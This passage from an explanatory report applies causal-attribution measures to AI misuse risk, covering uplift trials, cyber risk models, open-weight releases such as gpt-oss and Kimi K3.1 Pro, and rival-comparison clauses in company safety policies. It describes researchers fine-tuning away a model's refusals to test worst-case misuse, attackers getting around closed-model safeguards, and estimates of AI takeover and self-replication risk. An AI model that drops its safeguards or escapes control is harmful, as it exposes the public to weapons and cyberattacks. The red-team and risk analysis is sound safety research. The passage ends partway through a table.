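The generalists came closest, and the virologists, who know this work best, did worst. The medians for the whole panel imply a risk ratio of 2.25 and a probability of necessity of 0.56, whereas the actual ratio was below 1. This is a reason to be careful with similar forecasters' predictions about an epidemic, which are harder to check.

Learning the result did not change those forecasts much. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

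The forecasters would not have reacted very strongly to the opposite result either. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine that a future trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The fivefold gain in skill corresponds to a PN of 0.8 for completing the tasks, but the forecasts imply a PN of only 0.57 for an outbreak. The PN may be lower for an outbreak because novices cause only some outbreaks. If the gain in skill multiplied the risk from novices by 5 and left the rest unchanged, novices would have to account for about a third of the original 0.3%.

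The imagined trial result is more evidence about how fast AI is improving, but that calculation treats it as an intervention. The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. After seeing the actual results, they predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

### Newer trials

These predictions may be too low. Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes their predecessors made in 2025 and handle badly worded questions better. They conclude that future trials could show a larger effect.

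Trials of written work have had mixed results. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* covers a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan with AI as with the internet alone. Under the usual assumptions, that gives a PN of almost 0.8 for writing a plan, but not for carrying it out.

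Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, compared attack plans that non-experts wrote with and without an AI model. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Experts graded the plans, and the researchers, most of them at Amazon, confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. They found no effect for biological weapons that met their standard, but this does not show that p1 equals p0.

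Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a very small trial that the AI company Reflection ran before releasing its Beam model. Novices wrote plans using either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model, and Reflection concluded that neither offered material help. Because the trial had no group without AI, it could show which model helped more but not how much either adds to what people can do on their own. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

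### Risk models for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are frequent, so researchers have more data on them than on deliberate epidemics. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used such data to model nine kinds of attack, including ransomware and attacks that disrupt infrastructure. Many of the team work at SaferAI, which develops methods for managing AI risk. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes.

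A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), sets out the method. The researchers first estimate each quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from past cases and reports about real attackers. They then estimate how the quantities would change if AI reached a certain score on tests of hacking skill.

Nine cybersecurity experts made these second estimates for one of the nine models. They gave ranges as well as single figures, discussed their differences and then revised their answers. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the researchers used language models to simulate the experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. The simulated estimates of additional risk tended to be lower than those of the real experts.

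The researchers then put the estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each variable to those it influences. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the harm each time, which produces a distribution instead of a single figure.

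In seven of the nine models, the best AI available at the time raised expected harm above its level without AI. None of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase across the models. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions yet.

Dividing the added harm among the four quantities raises the same difficulty as dividing responsibility between smoking and asbestos. In an invented example without AI, 20 groups each make 5 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and causes $100 million of damage if it succeeds. With AI, 24 groups each make 6 attempts a year with a 0.2% chance of success and the same damage per success. Expected annual harm rises from $10 million to $28.8 million. Removing only AI's effect on the chance of success would cut the $28.8 million by 50%, and removing only its effect on the number of groups, or only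 its effect on attempts per group, would cut it by about 17%. The three cuts add up to about 83%, but removing all three effects together would cut the harm by only 65%.

Expected harm is also not a probability, so the 65% is not a PN. Calculating a PN requires an event, such as at least one successful attack in a year. The probability of that event is 9.5% without AI and 25% with it, which gives a PN of 0.62 and a PS of 0.17. The companion paper suggests reporting the probability that annual damage exceeds a certain amount, and exceeding that amount would work equally well as the event.

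### Why a Bayesian network does not determine PN

A Bayesian network can provide p1 and p0 if its arrows represent causes. The modeller sets the factor to "present", deletes any arrows pointing to it and calculates the probability of the event, then repeats this with the factor set to "absent". If the diagram is right, the results are the probabilities of the event when the factor is set by intervention, rather than when it is merely observed.

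PN also depends on whether the same attacks would succeed with and without AI. The tables give the chance of success in each case, but not this overlap. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, show that many structural causal models can fit the same network. Each model has a definite PN, so the network alone gives only a range.

Take 1,000 invented attackers, of whom 100 are skilled:

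| | Attackers | Succeed with AI | Succeed without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Unskilled | 900 | 90 | 9 |
| All | 1,000 | 180 | 89 |

From the last row, PN for a successful attack with AI is at least (180 − 89)/180, or 0.51, and could be as high as 1. Under monotonicity, it would be 0.51.

Galhotra and Halpern use a different assumption to get a single value. They assume that once the network includes everything that influences the event, what happens with the factor is independent of what would happen without it. The success of an attack with AI then provides no further information about whether it would have succeeded without AI, so PN is 1 − p0. For the attackers as a whole, that is 1 − 0.089, or about 0.91.

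This value is too high because a hidden influence (skill) affects both outcomes. Attackers who succeed with AI are more likely than others to be skilled, and skilled attackers usually succeed without AI too. Including skill in the network gives a PN of 0.2 for the skilled attackers who succeed and 0.99 for the unskilled ones. Each group accounts for half of the successes, so the overall PN is about 0.6. Galhotra and Halpern acknowledge that the independence assumption is not always appropriate and that hidden influences can make it fail.

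If the outcomes with and without AI are independent, PN is close to 1 for a rare event whatever p1 is, as it was when chaos made the weather in two worlds unrelated. With p0 set to the 0.3% from the survey on epidemics, PN would be 0.997 even if AI had no effect on the risk.

Pearl's three steps for calculating a counterfactual do not avoid the problem. Galhotra and Halpern argue that the steps work for structural causal models but not, as Pearl thought, for Bayesian networks. Their counterexample amounts to a coin that somebody has tossed and seen land heads. The steps still give only a one-half chance that the coin landed heads, because a Bayesian network contains the odds of the toss but not the circumstances that decided it.

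A network can still help investigators after an attack, because they can enter what they know about the attacker. Under monotonicity, PN in the example is 0.11 for an attacker known to be skilled and 0.9 for one known to be unskilled.

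## The release of OpenAI's gpt-oss weights

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models under the name gpt-oss. Its researchers had first tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) concluded that publishing that model would add only a small amount of risk. That amounts to claiming that the probability of a disaster with the release (p1) is only slightly higher than without it (p0). The researchers measured neither probability, and p0 depends on which other models people could have used instead.

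### A test of the worst case

Developers of open-weight models usually report how often the published version refuses harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this inadequate, because anybody with the weights can train the refusals away. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. They also trained one version to do well at biology using a web browser, and another to solve puzzles from hacking competitions.

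They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to represent the most an attacker could get from a closed model by tricking it. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help with known threats that they could not have got otherwise.

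On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On outside tests, it did about as well as o3 and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1. It was generally the strongest of the open models, with a clear lead on a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. But without the extra training and the browser, gpt-oss was matched or nearly matched by an existing open model on most of the biology tests. The extra training hardly improved its hacking. The modified model still did worse than o3, and no model completed any of the simulated attacks on a computer network without hints.

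The comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, because the researchers did not give the rival models the same harmful training. But they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might make gpt-oss more capable of harm than they did.

### Three baselines

Inferring probabilities from test scores requires assuming that models with similar scores pose similar risks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that other things may matter, such as how easy a model is to run. If the assumption holds, p1 is close to p0 and the fraction of attributable risk (FAR) is close to 0. This is a stronger claim than saying that the release adds little absolute risk, because for a rare disaster p1 − p0 is small even when FAR is 0.8.

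The claim holds only against a particular baseline. Suppose the annual risk of some AI-enabled disaster is 0.50% with gpt-oss available. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| What remains in the comparison world | p0 | FAR | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models and the other open models | 0.45% | 0.10 | 0.0005 |
| Closed models only | 0.20% | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| No AI | 0.10% | 0.80 | 0.004 |

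Each row covers a different factor. The 0.10 is for gpt-oss, the 0.60 for all open models together and the 0.80 for AI as a whole. A critic who used the 0.80 against OpenAI would be blaming one release for everything AI does. OpenAI could fairly cite the 0.10 to defend its decision to release the weights, but a legislator considering a ban on open weights needs the 0.60.

The figure for closed models also depends on how well their safeguards work. The researchers compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that never refuses, which in effect assumes that attackers can get around the safeguards completely. If that were true, p0 in the middle row would be much nearer to 0.50%, whereas perfect safeguards would bring it nearer to the 0.10% for a world without AI.

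Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could push open models to dangerous levels without any single large step. For example, 15 successive releases, each with a FAR of 0.10, would multiply the risk by almost five. Each developer could truthfully say that 90% of the disasters would have happened without its model, although 79% would not have happened if none of the 15 models had been released. Some companies' safety rules nevertheless use their rivals' models as the baseline.

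### Marginal risk since 2024

OpenAI's comparison resembles an approach published 18 months earlier. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology, such as web search. Under this definition, the analyst chooses which baseline to use.

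*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for assessing the risk added by open models. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, examines existing defences, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The second step amounts to estimating p0 and the fourth to estimating p1 − p0. Defences matter because a good one can lower both p0 and p1. For example, a filter that catches fraudulent emails works whether a person or an open model wrote them.

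Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams. They found that most studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. They also thought researchers had disagreed so much partly because their studies covered different steps.

The evidence has improved since then, though unevenly. The trial with laboratory novices compared AI with the internet alone, so it concerns AI as a whole rather than open weights. The gpt-oss study compared a new open model with existing ones, but only on capability. The clearest evidence of actual misuse concerns images. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This finding does not give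 a probability of necessity (PN), since some offenders would have found other tools, but the developer of a closed model could have ended their access to it.

Most developers still do not do what OpenAI did. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed four ways of evaluating open models that take their particular risks into account. They then reviewed 37 families of models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, likewise find that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with a baseline. (Their framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the developer Z.AI.)

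### Bringing a disaster forward

Other open models were nearly as capable as gpt-oss when it came out, so its p0 was high from the start. Releasing a model far ahead of all other open models would make more difference, but only until another developer published an equally capable one.

Suppose that the annual risk of a disaster is 1.5% when such a model is available and 0.3% when it is not (the survey of experts on epidemics gave the same two figures). If a company does not release its model, another developer will release an equivalent nine months later. Over one year, p1 is 1.5%. Without the release, the risk is at the lower level for nine months and at the higher level for three, so p0 is

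0.75 × 0.3% + 0.25 × 1.5% = 0.6%

and FAR is 1 − 0.6/1.5, or 0.60. Over ten years, p1 is 14.0% and p0 is 13.2%, because the two worlds differ only in the first nine months. FAR is then only 0.06.

The result also depends on how long the other developer takes. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. These are delays between closed and open models, so they are only a rough guide to the delay between one open model and the next.

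| Delay before an equivalent appears | FAR over one year | FAR over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 9 months | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 22 months | 0.80 | 0.14 |

With a delay of nine months, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 0.009 over both one year and ten years. A planner who uses PS therefore gets the same answer for any period that includes the nine months, whereas one who uses FAR can make the release look important or unimportant by choosing the deadline.

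A small FAR can be misleading here because, as Greenland and Robins pointed out, it leaves out cases that the exposure only hastened. Suppose attackers hit 120 companies in the ten years after a release, one a month, and would have hit each company nine months later without the release. The release then hastened all 120 attacks, but 111 of the companies would have been hit by the end of the ten years anyway, so FAR is 9/120, or 0.075.

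Hastening an attack can do real damage. A company might have used the nine months to fix the flaw the attackers exploited, and someone who dies nine months early has lost nine months of life. It would be sensible to report both FAR and how much earlier the harm came, just as climate scientists can report how many degrees warming added to a heatwave.

After a disaster, investigators also know when it happened, which greatly helps them estimate PN. Suppose again that the annual risk is 1.5% with the release and 0.3% without it, and that the event is at least one disaster in ten years. If the first disaster came within nine months of the release, there is an 80% chance that it would not have happened without the release, and an 87% chance that no other disaster would have followed in the rest of the ten years. PN is therefore about 0.8 × 0.87, or 0.70. If the first disaster came later, PN is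 0, because an equivalent model would have been available by then anyway. The FAR of 0.06 is a weighted average of these two values, and it is low because only about 8% of first disasters come in the first nine months.

This assumes that the other developer would have kept to the same schedule. It might have built its model on the first company's weights, or published it only because the first company did. In either case, the equivalent would have taken more than nine months without the first release, and FAR would be higher. A company that argues "somebody else would have released it anyway" needs evidence of what the others were planning at the time, and their later releases are only weak evidence of that.

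### Releases that also prevent disasters

The calculations so far assume monotonicity, which is doubtful for open weights because a release may also prevent disasters. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can run open models on their own computers to look for flaws and respond to attacks, without depending on a few closed providers. Open weights also let outside researchers study how a model works internally and how to make it safer.

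The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers both effects in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay he wrote soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The essay concerns open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt guesses that releasing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where nobody releases them and closed models have good safeguards. This estimate covers the whole class of models, and a single release would add much less once others were available.

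Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people. Greenblatt thinks the models would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean only 30,000 expected deaths a year, so much of his estimate must come from a larger increase or from deadlier pandemics. He stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

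Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits of releasing the models probably outweigh the deaths from misuse, because open weights would help outside researchers with safety work and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Both should reduce the risk of losing control of much more powerful AI later. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people, or about 1.6 billion out of a population of 8.2 billion. Reducing these expected deaths by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives, enough to make up for a year of misuse.

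This makes the benefit look easy to achieve, but an equally tiny increase in takeover risk would double the harm. Greenblatt admits that open models could raise this risk, for example by helping outside researchers build more capable AI. Nobody can measure an effect of one part in 16,000, so his conclusion depends mainly on his judgement that the research and public awareness help more than they hurt. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Greenblatt doesn't campaign for releasing such models, and he expects open weights to become harmful overall once models can greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help.

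If Greenblatt is right that a release can cause some disasters and prevent others, its PN is hard to pin down. Consider 10,000 equally likely futures, with invented numbers:

| Disaster | Futures with the release | Futures without it |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic started with the model's help | 10 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 85 | 100 |
| Either | 95 | 100 |

The release lowers the risk of a disaster from 1% to 0.95%, so FAR is 1 − 100/95, or about −0.05. Even with a negative FAR, the release can still cause disasters. If the 10 pandemics happen in futures that would otherwise have had no disaster, the release prevents 15 disasters and causes 10 others, so PN for a disaster of either kind is 10/95, or about 0.11.

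The two totals alone are not enough to work this out. Without monotonicity, FAR is only a lower bound on PN. When p1 is at or below p0, that bound is zero or negative, so PN for a rare disaster could be anything from 0 to 1. With the totals in the table, PN would be 0 if the release prevented 5 disasters and the other 95 would have happened anyway. It would be 1 if the release prevented all 100 original disasters and caused 95 different ones.

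In this example, knowing what kind of disaster occurred would be enough to tell whether it would have happened without the release, since PN is 1 for a pandemic and 0 for a loss of control. A planner who wanted fewer disasters could reasonably approve the release, and a court could later find that it had caused a pandemic.

Investigators would find it harder to separate the two effects for cyberattacks. The same open model may help defenders fix one flaw and attackers find another. A successful attack looks much the same with or without the release, and perhaps nobody knows which attacks the defenders prevented.

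### Two ways of releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also change what it releases. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and had published the weights by early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company first removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and exercises but kept general coding. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

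*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the effect. The model had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, and had three attempts at each. A version trained with the cyber material solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81.0% for the published version.

Here the factor is the cyber material and the event is that the model solves a task. Of 1,000 such tasks, the unfiltered model would solve 905 and the filtered one 810. If the material never makes the model fail a task it would otherwise solve (monotonicity), it is necessary for 95 of the 905 successes, so PN is 0.105. The material would also have turned 95 of the filtered model's 190 failures into successes, so PS is 0.5. The filter looks trivial judged by PN but quite effective judged by PS. Without monotonicity, PN could range from 0.105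 to 0.21, and PS from 0.5 to 1.

These figures compare two ways of releasing the model. Deciding whether to release it at all requires a different baseline. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that on the same test, Moonshot's previous open model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%. The published model was necessary for at least 59% of its successes when compared with K3 alone, but the lower bound is 0 when it is compared with V4.1-Flash. The filter lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above V4.1-Flash's to below it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim.

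A model that scores lower than a rival can still add to what an attacker can do, because the attacker can download both and use whichever works. V4.1-Flash fails 143 tasks out of 1,000, and K3.1 Pro might solve all of those or none of them. To find out how much K3.1 Pro adds, Moonshot would have to report which tasks each model solved as well as the averages. OpenAI would have to do the same in its comparison of gpt-oss with other open models.

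The scores also show how quickly p0 can change. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, was far behind the leading models in a UK test of hacking. Three months later, its successor solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. If an equivalent model arrives after three months instead of nine, the one-year FAR in the earlier example falls from 0.60 to 0.20.

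Moonshot's 81.0% is for the model as published, whereas OpenAI tested gpt-oss after harmful training. Somebody with enough computing power could try to train the missing skills into K3.1 Pro. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences for open models, because adding knowledge that a model never had is harder than removing its refusals. But they note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it.

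Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss, whose developers had cut some of its biology data by about half, did as well on biology tests as a similar model without the cut. Casper and colleagues expect filtering training data to be especially difficult where harmful and useful skills overlap, as they do in cybersecurity. Greenblatt guesses that filtering out virology data, or making a model unlearn it, might cut the risk from biological weapons by a factor of two or three. Under the usual assumptions, that would give a PN of 0.5 to 0.67 for not taking such a measure, much higher than the 0.105 in Moonshot's test.

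Developers can also release a model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model, then let other people use it online, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release hardly changes the risk over ten years if it only postpones the same attacks, but some of those attacks will never succeed if the partners use the time to fix flaws.

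A court would have to decide which of these alternatives to compare with what the company did. Suppose that the annual risk of a serious cyberattack is 0.4% without a release, 0.9% with a filtered release and 1.0% with an unfiltered one. The company publishes the unfiltered model and an attack follows. Under the usual assumptions, PN is 0.6 for the release but only 0.1 for the failure to filter. The "but for" test asks about the defendant's wrongful conduct, so the claimant would win if publishing the weights was itself wrongful, and lose if the only wrong was leaving the cyber material in.

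If the company had filtered the model and an attack had followed anyway, PN for the release would still be 1 − 0.4/0.9, or 0.56. The filter would have prevented a tenth of the attacks, but it would barely have changed the company's position in a lawsuit over an attack that still occurred.

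## Safety policies that compare a model with its rivals

Several AI companies' safety policies say that if a rival releases a similar model with weaker protections, the company may weaken its own, on the reasoning that somebody else would have released such a model anyway. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks. At least six of them compared their models with rivals' in some way: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Such comparisons give strange results when two companies do the same thing, because each can truthfully claim that its own model made no difference.

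### The clauses and how they have changed

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Under a broader clause, added in October 2024 and still in the policy in May 2025, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

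Anthropic dropped this clause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The reasoning behind the clause now shapes the whole policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

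The new policy restricts how Anthropic may use the argument that other developers would pose the same risk anyway. If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly with this argument, it must explain how its models and protections compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve. Comparisons can also make Anthropic stricter. For example, if it is clearly the first to build a model that can automate AI research, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.

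OpenAI added its clause to the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The clause lets the company adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". OpenAI must announce any change publicly, ensure that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

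OpenAI was still using this framework in September 2026, when it placed a model called Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had announced in August that it was rewriting the document. No finished rewrite seems to have appeared by early December, so the clause probably still applies.

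Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower one that allows it to adjust a model's security if the model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. DeepMind justifies this by saying that some protections benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues wrote a month after the September revision, so their account does not cover any later changes.

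### Meta's test and the probability of necessity

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, first published in 2025, based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning a sequence of events that could lead to catastrophe. A model reached the critical threshold if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

Meta's test is close to requiring a high probability of necessity (PN). Both compare the world with the model to a world without it, but Meta had to judge before anything happened, whereas PN assumes that the release and the event have both occurred. Taken literally, "would not occur" requires a PN of 1. A model that raised the annual risk of a disaster from 0.3% to 1.5% has a PN of 0.8 under the usual assumptions, so it might not meet the test.

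PN is an odd choice for deciding what to release. Suppose one model doubles the annual risk of a disaster from 10% to 20%, and another raises it from one in a billion to one in a million. PN is 0.5 for the first model and 0.999 for the second, so only the second is likely to reach Meta's threshold. But the first adds about 100,000 times as much risk. Its probability of sufficiency (PS) is 0.11, while the second model's is about one in a million. Meta did consider sufficiency, but it asked only whether the scenario could lead to a catastrophe, not how likely the model was to bring the scenario about.

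Meta has since written a new policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta had evaluated its Muse Spark model under an updated framework. Meta may therefore no longer use the 2025 test to decide what to release.

### Two equivalent releases

All these comparisons share a weakness that is clearest when two firms release equivalent models. In a hypothetical case, either release alone would raise the annual risk of a disaster from 0.3% to 1.5%, and the second would add no further risk.

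| | Firm B does not release | Firm B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A does not release | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Firm A releases | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Suppose both firms release their models and a disaster follows. The risk would have been 1.5% with or without firm A's model, so the fraction of attributable risk (FAR) for its release is 1 − 1.5/1.5, or 0. The same is true of firm B. Without either model, the risk would have been 0.3%, so the FAR for the two releases together is 1 − 0.3/1.5, or 0.8. Under exogeneity and monotonicity, each FAR equals the corresponding probability of necessity (PN). Both models would pass Meta's test, although four in five such disasters would not have happened if neither firm had released its model.

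This is overdetermination, in which two or more factors were each enough for an event, so none was individually necessary. Out of 1,000 equally likely sets of background conditions, 15 lead to a disaster when both firms release. Of these, 3 lead to one even if neither firm releases, and the other 12 lead to one if at least one firm releases. Because either release is enough in those 12, the separate PNs add up to less than the joint PN. With smoking and asbestos, they added up to more because many cancers needed both.

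PS is more informative, but it depends on what the other firm has done. If firm B has not released its model, releasing firm A's model has a PS of 0.012, the same as for both releases together. If firm B has already released, firm A's PS is 0. If firm A thinks there is a 50% chance that firm B will release, the risk without firm A's model is 0.9%, which gives a PS of 0.006 and a PN of 0.4. A planner can therefore use PS to see that each release is dangerous by itself, but only by calculating it for a world without the other release.

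The zeros are also correct only if each firm would have released its model regardless of what the other did, and a rival clause can make that false. If firm B dropped its protections only because firm A had, then stopping firm A would have stopped both. Firm A's PN would be 0.8 and firm B's would still be 0. By this measure, a clause meant to show that a company adds little risk can make the first company to relax its protections responsible for the effects of both releases.

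### Assessing the firms as a group

The simplest fix is to treat both releases as one factor and use their joint probability of necessity, 0.8. This is the right figure for a regulator who can restrict both firms, but neither firm can use it to decide what to do by itself or how much of the damage to pay for. Equal sharing, the rule used for smoking and asbestos, would assign 40% to each firm and 20% to the background, but it only addresses the question of payment.

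Using joint PN also requires deciding which firms belong to the group. Adding an irrelevant firm, such as a bakery, would leave the joint PN at 0.8, so the group should be the smallest one whose absence changes the risk. If a third firm releases an equivalent model, the joint PN of the first two drops to 0. A regulator with power over only two of the three firms could not then reduce the risk by restricting them, however large the joint PN of all three.

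A fixed baseline has a similar effect, and nobody has to list the members. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, already uses one for some biological and chemical risks. The test is whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. If the risk with those tools was 0.3%, each firm in the example gets a FAR of 0.8, whatever its rival has released. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers fixed baselines clear and consistent but warns that they could handicap a developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards. Each firm also answers for the full 0.8, so the FARs add up to 1.6, even though neither firm can reduce the world's annual risk to 0.3% by acting alone.

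### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Lawyers have a different way to handle cases where the "but for" test fails. In *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), the legal scholar Richard Wright developed an idea of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré into a test often called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result.

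Suppose that in one of the 12 disasters that needed at least one release, the attacker got the same decisive help from both models. Firm A's release, the attacker's intentions and the other background conditions were together sufficient for the disaster. Without firm A's release, the remaining conditions in that set are not sufficient, because the set doesn't include firm B's release. Firm A's release was therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so was firm B's.

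Williams, Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a worker who developed mesothelioma after asbestos exposure at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each company can argue that he would have fallen ill without its mine, so each mine has a PN of 0. But any two mines form a sufficient pair that needs both members, so every mine passes Wright's test. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold each company liable, and Williams and her co-authors think AI companies could be treated the same way.

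The test's main weakness is that it counts too many things as causes. If an attacker consulted a model but also had a textbook that would have been enough, one can leave the textbook out of the set, just as one left out firm B, and the model becomes a cause of an attack that would have happened without any AI. The test also gives only a yes or no, so it doesn't measure how much a cause mattered. And it requires investigators to know which conditions were sufficient, which they rarely do for an epidemic or a cyberattack. From the risks in the table alone, they could conclude only that a disaster has at least an 80% chance of being one of the 12 cases in which either release was enough.

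### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) defines "actual cause" using structural causal models. Roughly, a factor caused an event if both occurred and the event depends on the factor under some permitted setting of other variables. The definition also excludes any part of a proposed cause that is not needed. In the example, the disaster depends on firm A's release when firm B is set to "does not release", so firm A's release was an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so was firm B's.

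Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), turned this into a number. The degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of changes to the actual situation that would make the event depend on the factor. For firm A, one change is enough (removing firm B's release), so its degree of responsibility is 1/2. Firm B's is also 1/2. In the case of the five mines, three others have to be removed before the illness depends on a given mine, so each gets 1/4. If a factor was necessary as things stood, k is 0 and its responsibility is 1.

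The degree of responsibility of 1/2 applies only to the 12 disasters that needed at least one release. Both firms get 0 for the other 3, which we can assume had nothing to do with AI. Investigators who can't tell which kind of disaster occurred could average over all 15, which gives each firm 0.8 × 1/2, or 0.4. Equal sharing also gives each firm 40%, but the two methods would differ for a disaster that needed both releases. Each firm's equal share would then be half, while its degree of responsibility would be 1.

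This table shows, for one of the 12 disasters, how records of what the attacker did can change the answer. In the second case, the attacker used only firm A's model but would have switched to firm B's if necessary.

| | PN | Necessary element of a sufficient set? | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
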